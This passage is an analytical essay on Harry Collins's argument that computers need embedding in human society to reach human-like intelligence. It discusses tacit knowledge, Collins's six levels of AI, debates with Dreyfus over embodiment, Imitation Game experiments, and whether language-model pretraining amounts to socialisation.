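# Whether learning from everyday language can embed computers in society, and the case against incremental progress

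## The two claims and the ideas they rest on

Harry Collins is a British sociologist of science who holds that human intelligence belongs to societies more than to individual brains. Children get their language, their manners and most of what they know from the people around them, and Collins thinks a computer would have to do something similar before it could match a person. In *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins (2018) set this view against the excitement over deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI). In deep learning, large networks of simple artificial units learn patterns from data.

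Collins built the book on two claims. The first is that a computer will lack full human-like intelligence, and will neither speak a natural language such as English fluently nor pass a severe Turing test, "unless it is fully embedded in normal human society". The second is that no computer will become fully embedded through "incremental progress based on current techniques". (The wording comes from Conversational Leadership's web page *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*, which quotes both claims in full.) In a Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether a human or a machine is answering. A severe test, or a "demanding" one in Collins's later papers, has skilled judges and plenty of time.

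Put as an argument, the claims become two premises with a conclusion that Collins plainly intends:

- **Premise 1.** A computer will have full human-like intelligence only if it is embedded in human society.
- **Premise 2.** Incremental progress on current techniques will not embed a computer in human society.
- **Conclusion.** Incremental progress on current techniques will not give a computer full human-like intelligence.

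The logic is more or less sound. Suppose small improvements alone did produce a computer with human-like intelligence. By Premise 1, that computer would be embedded in society, and small improvements would have put it there, which Premise 2 rules out. The one weak point is the word "alone". A company might take a model that had improved by small steps and then give it a new kind of social life, such as ten years as a member of a family. For the argument to hold, Collins has to count that arrangement as more than incremental progress, which seems fair.

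Under premise 1, embedding in society is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. Cats and dogs are raised in human families, yet they never learn to talk. If a computer passed a severe test after being given only more data and computing power, that would refute the conclusion without showing which premise was false. Perhaps the computer didn't need to be embedded in society, or perhaps the extra data had embedded it. People who think language models refute Collins can mean either of these two objections.

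Collins never said that embedding a computer was impossible. In an interview about the book, he told Justin Richards that "somebody has to create some breakthrough", and that it would not come until people saw the problem as one of making social machines rather than brains. His later writing is somewhat more hopeful about language models. He also thinks it is useful for critics to say "never" even when they turn out to be wrong, because builders who prove them wrong have to find out what was missing, and everyone learns from that.

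### Collins as a critic of AI

Collins worked at the universities of Bath and Cardiff and is now an honorary professor at University College London. He has mainly studied the physicists who look for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time that reach the Earth from events such as the merger of two black holes. He spent some 45 years among them and watched from the inside as they took five months, from September 2015 to February 2016, to satisfy themselves that their first detection was real. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that, although he is not a physicist, he has twice passed an imitation game, a Turing test played between people, in which he answered questions as if he were a gravitational-wave physicist. He had learned the physicists' language by talking with them, without learning to do their work. He calls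 this kind of fluency interactional expertise.

Premise 1 draws on that experience, which shows that long immersion can be enough for a person who already has an ordinary upbringing. Two successes by one immersed sociologist can't show whether anything short of immersion would also be enough.

Collins's criticism of AI goes back to the 1980s and runs through three books. He has made much the same complaint throughout, that the builders have not noticed they need machines capable of joining a society. In lecture slides from 2016, he was already telling sociologists that computers would not mimic human performance until they could be "embedded in social life". The first premise therefore predates both the book and his interest in deep learning, while the second is his verdict on a particular technology at a particular time.

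This difference affects how far to trust Collins on each. In a review of the book, *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) welcomed the sociology but found the book poorly connected to current work in AI. It says little about the techniques themselves, and Collins's own publications make up about half of its short bibliography. Another reviewer, Chris Timms (2018), complained in *Computer says* that Collins tries to explain everything with sociological concepts and leaves out evolution, motivation and the mechanisms of learning. Collins accepts much of the criticism about technique. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) lists his credentials as a month at the research centre Xerox PARC some decades ago, one small program that won a small prize, and some conversations with deep-learning experts. He adds that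 he "wouldn't have a hope" of passing an imitation game in AI. He replies that he is an expert on what AI is trying to copy, namely human knowledge. This is a decent defence of Premise 1, but it supports Premise 2 much less, because Premise 2 is a forecast about what a technique can be made to do.

### Socialisation, tacit knowledge and embedding

Socialisation is how a newcomer acquires a group's language, norms and unspoken knowledge by living among its members or talking with them. A toddler learns the word "rattle" because a parent holds up the same object and says the same word day after day. Collins divides the process into stages, though he admits the divisions are a little arbitrary. The family home supplies spoken language and the first moral ideas. School adds written language and early technical concepts, and a trade or a university adds a specialist's vocabulary and skills.

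Much of what new members learn from old ones is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Nearly every adult knows what counts as dirty in their own society. A shoe is fine on the floor but dirty on the dinner table, even if it is new, and few people could write down a rule that got all such cases right. Collins uses tacit knowledge to tell a real social group from a mere set of people. Brown-haired people are only a set, because anyone can pass as one on paper by lying about their hair. It is much harder to pass as a physicist when questioned by physicists, or as a Christian when questioned by Christians, because the impostor has to know things that nobody ever spelled out.

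Embedding in society means taking part in a human group so fully that one absorbs its language, judgements and changes as its members do. For example, someone who moves abroad may, after some years, laugh at the same jokes as the neighbours, find the same behaviour rude, and start using a new slang word in the same month as everyone else. Embedding is the result of socialisation, and it has to continue because the group keeps changing. Baum compares it to a sociologist's fieldwork, in which the researcher lives among people until he or she can make the same everyday judgements as they do, or very nearly the same. He takes the book's central argument to be that a computer must participate in society, and that observing society and processing data about it will always fall short.

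Embedding can be read in two ways. If it requires taking part, Premise 2 is easy to defend, because a program that only processes text takes part in nothing. But Premise 1 then becomes a bold claim, since it denies that any amount of reading could produce the performance of a participant. If embedding only requires absorbing a group's language and judgements, and taking part is just the usual way to do that, Premise 1 is close to obvious. The argument then depends on Premise 2, specifically on whether a machine can absorb these things from a written record. Collins tends to judge machines by how they perform in conversation, which fits the second reading better, though his stress on social life often suggests the first.

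### From written rules to learned patterns

AI was much easier to criticize when Collins began writing about it. Programmers wrote rules that were supposed to capture human thinking, an approach that critics later nicknamed "good old-fashioned AI". In the 1980s and 1990s it led to a boom in expert systems, programs whose makers interviewed human experts and tried to turn what they knew into code. Experts cannot state their tacit knowledge, so the code lacked it, along with their sense of when to break a rule. The rules were also "frozen in time", as Collins puts it, while the language and habits of the surrounding society kept changing, so someone had to update the program by hand to keep it current.

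Neural networks, the technology of deep learning, learn from examples instead of following a rulebook. A network consists of simple connected units, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training starts with random weights. A program feeds in an image of the letter A, compares the network's output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct answer more likely next time. After a great many adjustments, the network can recognise images of letters that were not in its training data, even though nobody has written down the features that define each letter.

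People often supply the correct answers by labelling thousands of pictures. Text doesn't need such labelling, because people already gave it an order when they wrote it, and a network can learn that order without anyone marking its output. Collins calls this "implicit supervision", and it is why he treats deep learning as a different sort of challenge from the expert systems he used to criticise. A network can pick up new patterns as people's writing changes, and in his view today's machines undergo "something much closer to human socialisation" than earlier ones did. The most serious challenge to Premise 2, which Collins himself proposed, starts from this concession.

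Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, go through two broad phases of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a corpus, a large collection of text or speech. Collins explains the idea with the predictive text on his computer. He typed "What is the highest mountain in t", and the computer suggested "he world", since that is how people usually finish the sentence. Then he invented a country called "typlop grubston", wrote a few lines about its impressive mountains, and began the same question about it. Those few lines had shifted the software's statistics enough that, by the time he reached the "g" of "grubston", it was suggesting the rest of the name.

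A language model does this on a vastly larger scale and takes far more of the preceding text into account. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If the piece that comes next had probability *p*, the training program computes a penalty of −log *p* and adjusts the weights to make it smaller. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the right continuation a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. The training program has no explicit rules for grammar, geography or good manners, so the model learns them only to the extent that they help to predict what people write.

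A model trained only to predict text is an unreliable assistant. Asked to name the highest mountain, it may well continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists. Post-training, the later phase, uses examples, human or AI ratings, or rewards to shape the model's behaviour so that it answers "Mount Everest". In the version that Collins describes, OpenAI's staff wrote sample answers to typical requests, and raters then ranked alternative answers from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, and used those scores to guide the chatbot's further training.

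Pretraining also has an end date. Collins observed that the ChatGPT he was using had learned from nothing written after 2021. He found this strange because its makers had given up the advantage that a learning machine has over a fixed set of rules.

### The six levels

Collins thinks AI has suffered from leaving the phrase "human-like intelligence" vague. In the 2018 book he divided the field's possible aims into six levels. The table follows the simplified version in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* (Collins, 2021).

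| Level | Collins's name | What the machines do | Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Engineered intelligence | Control devices, from thermostats to power stations | Hardly anyone thinks to ask |
| II | Asymmetrical prostheses | Take over human jobs, while people make up for their failings without noticing | Pass an undemanding one at most |
| III | Symmetrical culture-consumers | Handle social context, and other people's broken speech, as well as humans do | Pass a demanding one |
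| IV | Humanity-challenging culture-consumers | The same as Level III, by broadly the same mechanism as humans | Pass a demanding one |
| V | Autonomous human-like society | Develop human-like cultures of their own, in groups | Pass a demanding one |
| VI | Autonomous alien society | Form a society with a non-human kind of intelligence | Nobody would know what to ask |

A prosthesis here is anything that fits into society and does a job a human once did. The boundary between Levels I and II is vague, and Collins doesn't mind, because it depends mostly on whether people are inclined to call the device intelligent. The boundary he cares about is between Levels II and III, and he calls the jump across it "huge". In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, he placed the AI of the day at the top end of Level II, still a long way from Level III.

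The two levels differ in who can do repair, which means using context to make sense of speech or text that is broken, incomplete or mistaken. When a friend mutters, the listener usually works out the words from the situation. People also repair the output of machines, so smoothly that they give the machine the credit. Collins, for example, is 69 inches tall, which a calculator converts to 175.26 centimetres. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is too precise for a person's height, which changes by more than a tenth of a millimetre between breaths, so Collins rounds it to 175. Knowing how far to round is part of being good at arithmetic, and here Collins supplied that part. The relation is asymmetrical because the calculator cannot repair what people give it. At Level III, a machine copes with people's muddled, half-finished, context-bound talk as easily as they cope with its output.

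This is why full human-level competence, in the dispute over Collins's claims, means Level III. A machine can be far better than any person at a particular task and remain at Level II. Collins expects computers to outperform people in law examinations, and thinks they may do so in parts of chemistry and molecular biology, but he does not regard any of that as reaching Level III. The levels above that add things other than competence among humans. Level IV is about how the machine works inside. Level V requires machines with human-like bodies that found their own cultures, and Collins thinks it would probably be sensible not to build them.

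Collins's favourite illustration is AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go in days, to a standard no human can match. But a person sitting down to play in April 2020 would first have asked how their opponent was coping with the coronavirus crisis, while AlphaZero would just have made its move. Collins also mentions a joke from the 1970s about the perfect chess computer, which would find the best move and take no notice of the fire burning around it.

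The example is weak evidence about what machines can ever do. Nobody designed AlphaZero to chat, and it would not be hard today to join a chess program to a chatbot. The example better illustrates what Level III requires. Chess has fixed rules and a fixed goal, but starting a game politely in April 2020 depended on a situation that was a few weeks old and for which nobody had issued rules. A language model whose pretraining ended in 2019 could have made small talk about many subjects, but it would have learned nothing about the pandemic.

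Level III requires a high standard of performance, whatever produces it. Collins says explicitly that the machine need not be conscious. It also need not work as a brain does, although he suspects, while warning that this is outside his expertise, that some abstract imitation of the brain is the most promising route. HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001*, would qualify, and so would Samantha, the disembodied voice in *Her*. Questions about inner workings arise only at Level IV, and Collins finds them hard even to state because skilled people often act best when they are not attending to what they do. An opponent could therefore refute his claims with a machine that passed a properly demanding test, without proving that it understands or feels anything. Collins has written that he would be "delighted" to see such a machine and ready to say that human intelligence had been simulated,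 provided its makers had not used tricks to pass the test.

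## What human-like intelligence needs: a brain, a body or a society

Two older views compete with Collins's first premise. Many builders of AI have assumed that a good enough copy of the brain would give a machine human-like intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for decades AI's best-known critic, thought a machine would need a body as well. Collins developed his view largely by arguing against both, and he has since conceded something to each.

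### Kurzweil's brain and the cricket bat

Collins chose the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil to represent the brain view. In *How to Make a Mind*, Kurzweil (2013) describes the neocortex, a structure that only mammals have, as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, about 300 million of them in a human. When someone reads, for example, the lowest recognisers pick out strokes, the ones above them combine these into letters, and higher ones respond to words and eventually to ideas. The hierarchy learns one level at a time, or at most two, because each level has to be fairly settled before the next can build on it. Kurzweil thinks that engineers could build a digital neocortex on the same plan, with billions or trillions of recognisers, because it would not have to fit inside a skull.

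Collins told Richards that he would accept this picture for the sake of argument, although people who know about brains had told him it was far too simple. He wants to add one more level at the top, made up of the pattern recognisers in the brains of everyone else in a person's social groups. Signals in the hierarchy run down as well as up, so what people expect to see helps to settle what they do see, and Collins thinks this top-down half of recognition comes from society. For example, someone who grew up around cricket recognises a cricket bat, while someone from a country without cricket sees the same edges and wood but has nothing at the top of the hierarchy that matches them, and may see an odd sort of paddle.

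Collins's amendment presumably means that people get their categories from one another and keep correcting them against one another. Taken literally, it is false, because no nerves connect one person's brain to another's, and a cricketer stranded alone on an island would still recognize a bat. Kurzweil could accept most of what Collins presumably means. He writes that only humans have a body of knowledge that grows and passes down the generations, and he expects a digital neocortex to acquire it by reading the Web repeatedly, gaining new concepts each time. Both think a machine needs what people know, but they disagree about whether it could get that knowledge from documents.

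Some categories may not depend on other people. A founder of deep learning once told Collins about an algorithm that sorts handwritten digits into the right clusters only by how alike they look, and took this as proof that the categories are "really there". In his 2016 slides for the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, Collins partly agrees. Animals have no culture but still have to recognise food and danger, so evolution must have given them that ability, and probably gave it to humans too. Digits may even get their shapes from that inherited ability. But a person or a machine can't learn from appearance alone that 7 is a digit and Ω is not, because that depends on what people use the marks for. The cricket-bat argument therefore applies only to things that people classify by their use, though there are a great many of these.

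Like Collins, Halpin (2025) argues that AI looks for intelligence in the wrong place. In *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, he argues that AI research, including work on neural networks, has always located intelligence in the individual, and he traces this assumption to Locke and Kant's idea of the self-governing person.

### Knowledge that belongs to groups

Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. The website Commoncog describes relational tacit knowledge as knowledge that stays unwritten mostly because writing it down would be too much trouble, so scientists pick it up by talking to each other. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body learns by practice, such as how to ride a bicycle. Neither of these two kinds looks like a permanent barrier to machines, since people could write down the relational knowledge and engineers could build a robot that balances.

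The third kind, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a group, and people acquire it only by being socialised into it. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding through a busy city also takes collective knowledge, because the cyclist has to know what local drivers will tolerate. A cyclist who moves from Copenhagen to Cairo can still balance but has to learn again how to ride in traffic.

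In 1998, Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew a related distinction between two kinds of action. Mimeomorphic actions, such as a soldier's salute, are done with more or less the same movement every time, so a machine could salute well enough by copying the movement. Polimorphic actions, as Collins puts it, can require different behaviours on different occasions. A greeting may be a nod, a hug or a mild insult, depending on who is meeting whom, and "good morning" is no longer a greeting when said to the same colleague for the fifth time that morning.

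This was a strong objection to the rule-based programs of the 1980s, but it is weaker against a system that learns from millions of examples of people greeting each other. The distinction shows that a machine's behaviour has to vary with the social setting, but not whether a machine could learn this from examples.

Collins pictures society as groups nested inside groups, like a cauliflower whose florets consist of smaller florets. He calls this the fractal model because the same structure appears at every scale. The top level contains everyone who shares a native language and a basic moral code. Inside it are groups such as scientists, farmers and Christians. Scientists include physicists, and physicists include the people who study gravitational waves. Among those people are the builders of the detectors and a still smaller group who design the suspensions for the detectors' mirrors. Unlike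 florets, the groups overlap. Some physicists are Christian and others are Hindu, and one person belongs to many groups at once.

Two things stay the same at every level. Newcomers join by mixing with the members until they are fluent, and members can test them by asking questions. Speaking English therefore counts as an expertise in the same sense as gravitational-wave physics, and it seems less impressive only because so many people have it. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, blames the failure to notice this for all the films in which robots talk without difficulty, at a time when fluent speech from a real computer was "a distant dream". (The dream turned out to be less distant than he thought.)

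On this model, an individual is like a molecule whose atoms are the groups he or she belongs to. Collins also compares a person to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid around it, and says that the brain mostly extracts knowledge from the person's groups. But a stone in the same liquid gives no reading, so something about the thermometer matters too, and Collins later had to account for this.

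### Dreyfus's chair and Wittgenstein's lion

Dreyfus set out his position in the 1967 paper "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" and the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. One of his examples was the chair. Chairs vary too much in shape for a list of features to pick them all out. Their common feature is that people can sit on them, and sitting matters to creatures whose knees bend in a certain way and who write, attend lectures and get tired. A computer does none of this, so Dreyfus thought it would lack the concept of a chair, however many facts about chairs its programmers gave it. He drew on the philosopher Samuel Todes, who had argued that a moving body, with a front and a back and a need to stay upright, gives human experience its basic order.

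Collins notes in the slides that Todes, on the first page of his study, deliberately left out people's experience of other human beings. He thinks Dreyfus inherited this omission. Their disagreement is clearest over Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Dreyfus thought this was because a lion's body is so unlike ours. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints Collins's 1996 answer, which was that a talking lion would baffle us because nearly all its friends and acquaintances had been lions. Collins argued that a cub capable of conversation, if brought up among humans, would learn to talk about chairs as humans do, "in spite of its funny legs".

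The closest real case is Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been blind from birth and confined to a wheelchair, and had never fed herself or used the toilet by herself. Yet Sacks found that she spoke freely and eloquently, and judged her to have "exceptional intelligence and literacy". She had learned language through long conversations with the people who looked after her. The AI pioneer Douglas Lenat cited her case against Dreyfus, arguing that if Madeleine could become fluent without using her body in the ordinary way, a computer could become fluent without a body. Collins agreed with Lenat about the body but insisted that a computer would still need socialisation.

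One case described by a doctor is not much evidence, as Collins and his colleague Robert Evans admit. They say Sacks's account is "not a reliable source" for their purposes because he was writing with a different aim. Showing how far Madeleine's fluency went would take a careful test of her conversation on subjects she had only heard about.

Collins does agree with Dreyfus about societies as a whole. People who could not sit would never have invented chairs or ways of talking about them, and there would be no language of tennis if nobody played it. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) accepts the social embodiment thesis, that a community's language depends on the form of its members' bodies. He rejects the individual embodiment thesis, that each member needs such a body to learn the language. So an individual could join a human-like society without a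 human-like body, although the society could not have formed without members who had them. If joining did require such a body, he says, people with severe disabilities from birth would live cut off from everyone else.

This matters for computers because they don't have to found a society at Level III. A computer could be what Collins calls "parasitical" on a human society, using a language that human bodies helped to make. It would need to stay in contact with that society, however. Collins and Evans suspect that the language of someone who never practises an activity would deteriorate or become distorted without regular contact with people who do.

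### What people can learn by talking

The idea of interactional expertise generalises the point about Madeleine. Such expertise requires much more than knowing technical terms, as an argument from 2000 shows. Barry Barish was then the director of LIGO, an American project to build gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. Collins, borrowing an argument from a disaffected member of the project, told him that the team needed to do more research on noise first. Barish replied that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already brought the noise down to the required level, and that the extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins challenged this seemingly convincing answer by asking whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a set-up that the big detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new set-up could bring its own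 noise, although he regarded such noise as boring rather than fundamental.

Collins thinks large projects would fail without this kind of expertise. Each physicist masters one or two practical specialities and has to coordinate, by talking, with dozens of people whose work he or she cannot do. An outsider who learns to talk like the physicists therefore differs from any one of them only in lacking that person's practical specialities. Managers, peer reviewers and sports coaches who never played at the top level depend on the same ability.

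He and Evans took the idea furthest in their strong interactional hypothesis, which says that someone with only interactional expertise can in principle become so fluent that no test using language alone could distinguish them from a practitioner. On this view, a person who had been blind and in a wheelchair from birth could understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, just from talking at length with players. Collins and Evans offered the hypothesis as a bold guess for others to refute, and they later weakened it themselves. Children who hear no language early in life never become fluent, because the relevant part of the brain has not developed, and some disabilities from birth might affect the brain in comparable ways.

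### The Imitation Games

The Cardiff group began testing the idea with Imitation Games in 2004. In the basic version, a judge questions a pretender and a real member of the judge's own group, and has to say which is which. The theory predicts that pretenders will do well if they have spent their lives talking with the group they imitate.

Colour-blind people have done this, since nearly everyone around them sees colours and talks about them. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers' report that colour-blind pretenders were indistinguishable from people with normal colour vision. The group also tested perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it. People with perfect pitch are a minority who grow up surrounded by everyone else's talk, so they should find it easy to pose as ordinary listeners, while ordinary listeners should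 struggle to pose as them. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) report that overall, as the theory predicts, judges could not tell people well socialised in a group's language from full members, but could spot people who were not well socialised in it.

Collins reports that in games about blindness that used the same method, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only 13% of the time. He and Evans had chosen blindness to find where their hypothesis failed, and were surprised when it held up. All these early games used small numbers of people.

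Collins took a different kind of test, of whether he could pass as a physicist. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and a second physicist, through a go-between who concealed the addresses. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

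The result is impressive, but the rules rather favoured the candidate. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the organisers banned mathematical questions, that nobody asked anything personal (such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate), and that the answers were edited to remove stylistic giveaways. The nine judges could not ask follow-up questions. The physicist Alan Sokal, a well-known critic of sociologists of science, said he was struck by Collins's grasp of physics, but Collins records that Sokal doubted it would be enough for more ambitious sociological research.

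An independent team has since repeated the blindness test with many more judges. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, had eight blind and eight sighted people describe aloud how they would cross a busy street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges, including sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, decided whether each of the 32 descriptions was genuine. The table gives the judges' sensitivity, where zero means guessing. For a judge with no bias toward either answer, a sensitivity of 0.67 means about 63% correct.

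| Judges | Spotting sighted people posing as blind | Spotting blind people posing as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 (within the range of chance) |
| 136 sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 39 sighted specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Blind judges were best at catching sighted impostors, as the theory predicts. But sighted judges also caught blind impostors more often than chance, although the team had predicted they would not. A lifetime of listening to sighted people had not quite made the blind participants indistinguishable from them. The specialists had worked with blind people for years, but they were not significantly better than other sighted judges at catching sighted impostors.

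The two experiments aren't directly comparable. Arsal and colleagues used one fixed question and didn't let the judges ask follow-up questions, and the genuine blind descriptions were nearly twice as long as the sighted imitations, which may have helped the judges tell them apart. They also found a statistical weakness in the Cardiff study, which treated the results of people who had played several roles as if they came from different people. The safest conclusion is that talking with a group teaches people a great deal about a life they cannot lead. The strong hypothesis, that it can teach them everything that shows up in words, looks doubtful, at least for street-crossing.

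### How much body is left

Philosophers had a more basic objection, which games between people could not settle because every player had a body. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argued that Collins misunderstood embodiment and that his sociological outlook made this worse. The dispute peaked in a four-part exchange, *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007). In it, Selinger accepted that the evidence about learning through language was valuable but said that Collins had misdescribed it. He pointed out that Madeleine had a front and a back and a sense of where she was, even if she could do little with her limbs. He challenged Collins to show how something with no body at all could become fluent in any language.

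Collins admitted that he had proved less about the body's irrelevance than he had thought. But he replied that the body Selinger was defending had become a "vestigial thing", and that it would be more useful to find out whether and how the ability to become socialised declines as the body is reduced. Dreyfus thought that each had a point, but that Collins was still missing the importance of bodily engagement for full understanding. A year later, in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) summed up his side as "embedding, not embodying". He thought a minimal body would probably be enough for a machine to become embedded.

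Collins (2020) concedes more in *Interactional Imogen*, where he calls his earlier support for Lenat "over-hasty", partly because of an argument about pets. If Madeleine proved that bodies don't matter, somebody could argue in the same way that a cat would learn to talk if a family brought it up. Families do bring up cats, but the cats never talk because they have the wrong kind of brain. Madeleine had the right kind because she belonged to a species whose speech, hands, social life and brain had evolved together, and a computer has no such evolutionary history.

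Collins now separates three meanings of "body". The individual body is a particular person's body, and he still thinks its abilities hardly matter for learning a language. The species body is the typical body of a kind of animal, and it shaped how that animal's brain evolved. The generalised body is any body with the usual senses, including a feel for gravity and for up and down. Madeleine had a generalised body, and so do lions and dogs, so comparing living creatures can't show whether intelligence requires one. Collins leaves the burden of proof with those who think it does, and complains that they have never said how many senses a body could lose before intelligence became impossible.

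These concessions partly answer Timms's complaint about evolution. They also change the first premise, so that society is still necessary but so is a brain, or an equivalent, that can absorb what society offers. Collins says that if engineers could build such a thing without repeating human evolution, it might be socialised into any human society through conversation alone. Finding out whether this is possible is, he says, in effect the purpose of the science of AI. In 2020 he thought deep learning was promising but "not there yet".

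In 2007 Collins had no example to meet Selinger's challenge, but today's chatbots are a fairly good one. They have no front or back and no sense of gravity, and many learned mainly from text, yet they converse fluently in dozens of languages. It is therefore no longer plausible that ordinary fluency requires a body, or a brain with a human evolutionary history. A supporter of Dreyfus can still say that chatbots don't fully understand what they are talking about, or that a skilled judge could tell them from humans.

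### Minimal bodies and an octopus

In a survey published in 2011, most experts in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, thought that it would probably need only a minimal connection through text or voice, rather than a physical robot or a robot in a virtual world. Baum, who published the survey with two colleagues, recalls it in his review of Collins's book. He suspects that the experts are right and that Collins would disagree, because the book stresses face-to-face contact and even considers whether robots might have to do something like share meals with people.

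This is weak evidence. The experts worked in a field that would have had poor prospects if they were wrong, and they were guessing about machines that nobody had built. Their answer also conflicts with Collins less than Baum suggests. Baum asked how much body a machine would need, and Collins had already said in 2008 that a minimal one would probably be enough. The survey question also didn't distinguish between two kinds of machine connected to the world only by text: one that belongs to a group and talks with the same people for years, and one that only reads their old letters.

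In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a story about such a reader. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how each person will reply, and eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other castaway asks for comments on building a new coconut catapult, and later begs for advice on fighting off a bear with sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what coconuts, sticks or bears are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language, the marks and their patterns, cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects those marks to something outside language.

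Madeleine's case does not answer the octopus thought experiment, because she could hear and feel the world around her, and her carers talked to her about things she and they were dealing with together. Collins likewise knew what light, metal and money were before he heard physicists talk about interferometers. Interactional expertise in humans always builds on some experience of this kind.

Chatbots are a better answer, at least on performance, because current models give sensible advice about bears and catapults. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that their octopus had only two people's chatter to learn from, while a language model has read a great deal about bears. But then the dispute is about how much the text contains, and the fact that the model learned from form no longer settles whether it can be useful. They could also insist, perhaps rightly, that giving sensible advice is not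 the same as grasping meaning, but Level III is a standard of performance.

### Why the theory is partly on the side of language models

Of the three views, Dreyfus's leaves the least room for a language model. If people can understand tennis only by playing it, no amount of text about tennis will give a model that understanding. Collins holds that "language contains practice": what players learn with their bodies shapes how they talk, so a fluent listener can learn much of it without ever playing. He says people also pick up some of this understanding from patterns that nobody explains to them, in the relation between the words and the silences of a group's "linguistic corpus". This resembles pretraining, which adjusts a model to such patterns, including what people tend to leave unsaid. Collins accepts the connection and writes that his research programme is in one way "a friend" of the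 latest AI.

Collins's argument supports language models only up to a point. Understanding gained through language does not bring practical skill, so a model that talks well about tennis would still be unable to play. Collins also means spoken language, which he regards as a practice in its own right that people master by doing a lot of it among fluent speakers, as children do. Madeleine's carers answered her, and Barish argued back. During pretraining, nobody answers a model, which only reads what people have written, mostly to one another. The Imitation Games compared people who had talked with a group for years with people who had hardly met it. They did not include anyone who had read everything the group ever wrote but never spoken to a member, which is the human case most like a language model.

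## How much of social life a text corpus carries

Some years before language models became famous, Collins imagined a machine that reads everything but never meets anyone. In his slides for the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, he began with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions written in Chinese. In Collins's version, the man finds each question in an enormous look-up table, copies the answer beside it and passes it back. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but nobody does.

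Collins thinks nearly everyone has misread the experiment, including Searle. If it is only meant to show that a sensible answer doesn't prove understanding, a single question would do, such as "What is your favourite colour?" Collins focuses instead on Searle's undefended assumption that the room could keep up a conversation of any length. The room's table is fixed while the language outside keeps changing, so its answers would eventually stop passing for those of a fluent speaker.

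Collins then imagined the room connected to the internet, with a program that kept the table up to date by scanning everything people write, and perhaps one day everything they say on the phone. He asked whether the room would now be the equivalent of a socialised human being. He answered no, because Google ranked sources largely by popularity, while an insider can tell which sources deserve to be taken seriously. But he admitted on another slide that his critique might be "becoming less secure". In a talk the next year, *Artificial Intelligence, language and the net* (2017), he asked an audience of software testers whether the internet's "bath of language" already embeds programs in social life.

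Unlike the connected room, a language model doesn't keep updating itself, because its pretraining stops on a certain date. It also can't look up its answers as the room does, because no table would be big enough. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list. A model that copes with new questions must have extracted something more general than a list of answers, and the case for calling this socialisation depends on how much of what it extracted is social.

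### Patterns that people put there

Collins describes learning from text as implicitly supervised rather than unsupervised, because people had already put the patterns in the text. He says the same of learning from handwritten digits, since people invented those too.

The penalty for wrong predictions makes the network learn social patterns along with grammatical ones. Suppose a training text reads "His phone rang during the funeral, and everyone", and the next word is "glared". A model that gives "clapped" the same probability receives a higher penalty than one that has learned, in whatever form, that phones should be silent at funerals. Stories, complaints, apologies and advice columns all depend on such rules, often without stating them, and each example shifts the weights a little. I think this is the best reason to call pretraining a form of socialisation, since human newcomers also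 learn most norms from how people react rather than from hearing them stated.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that people, too, follow norms by completing patterns. On this theory, a person in effect answers "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" If this is right, a language model learns norms in much the way people apply them. But the theory models people on language models from the start, so it can't be evidence that the two are alike.

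The computer scientist Alan Blackwell was less impressed by this kind of learning. Writing in 2015 about programs that recognise pictures, he pointed out that thousands of people earn pennies for labelling the training examples, and that a program counts as successful when it matches their labels. In a passage that Collins quotes, he wrote that the performance "appears human because it is human". He called the AI industry a "subjectivity factory" that replays people's judgements and then claims they are objective.

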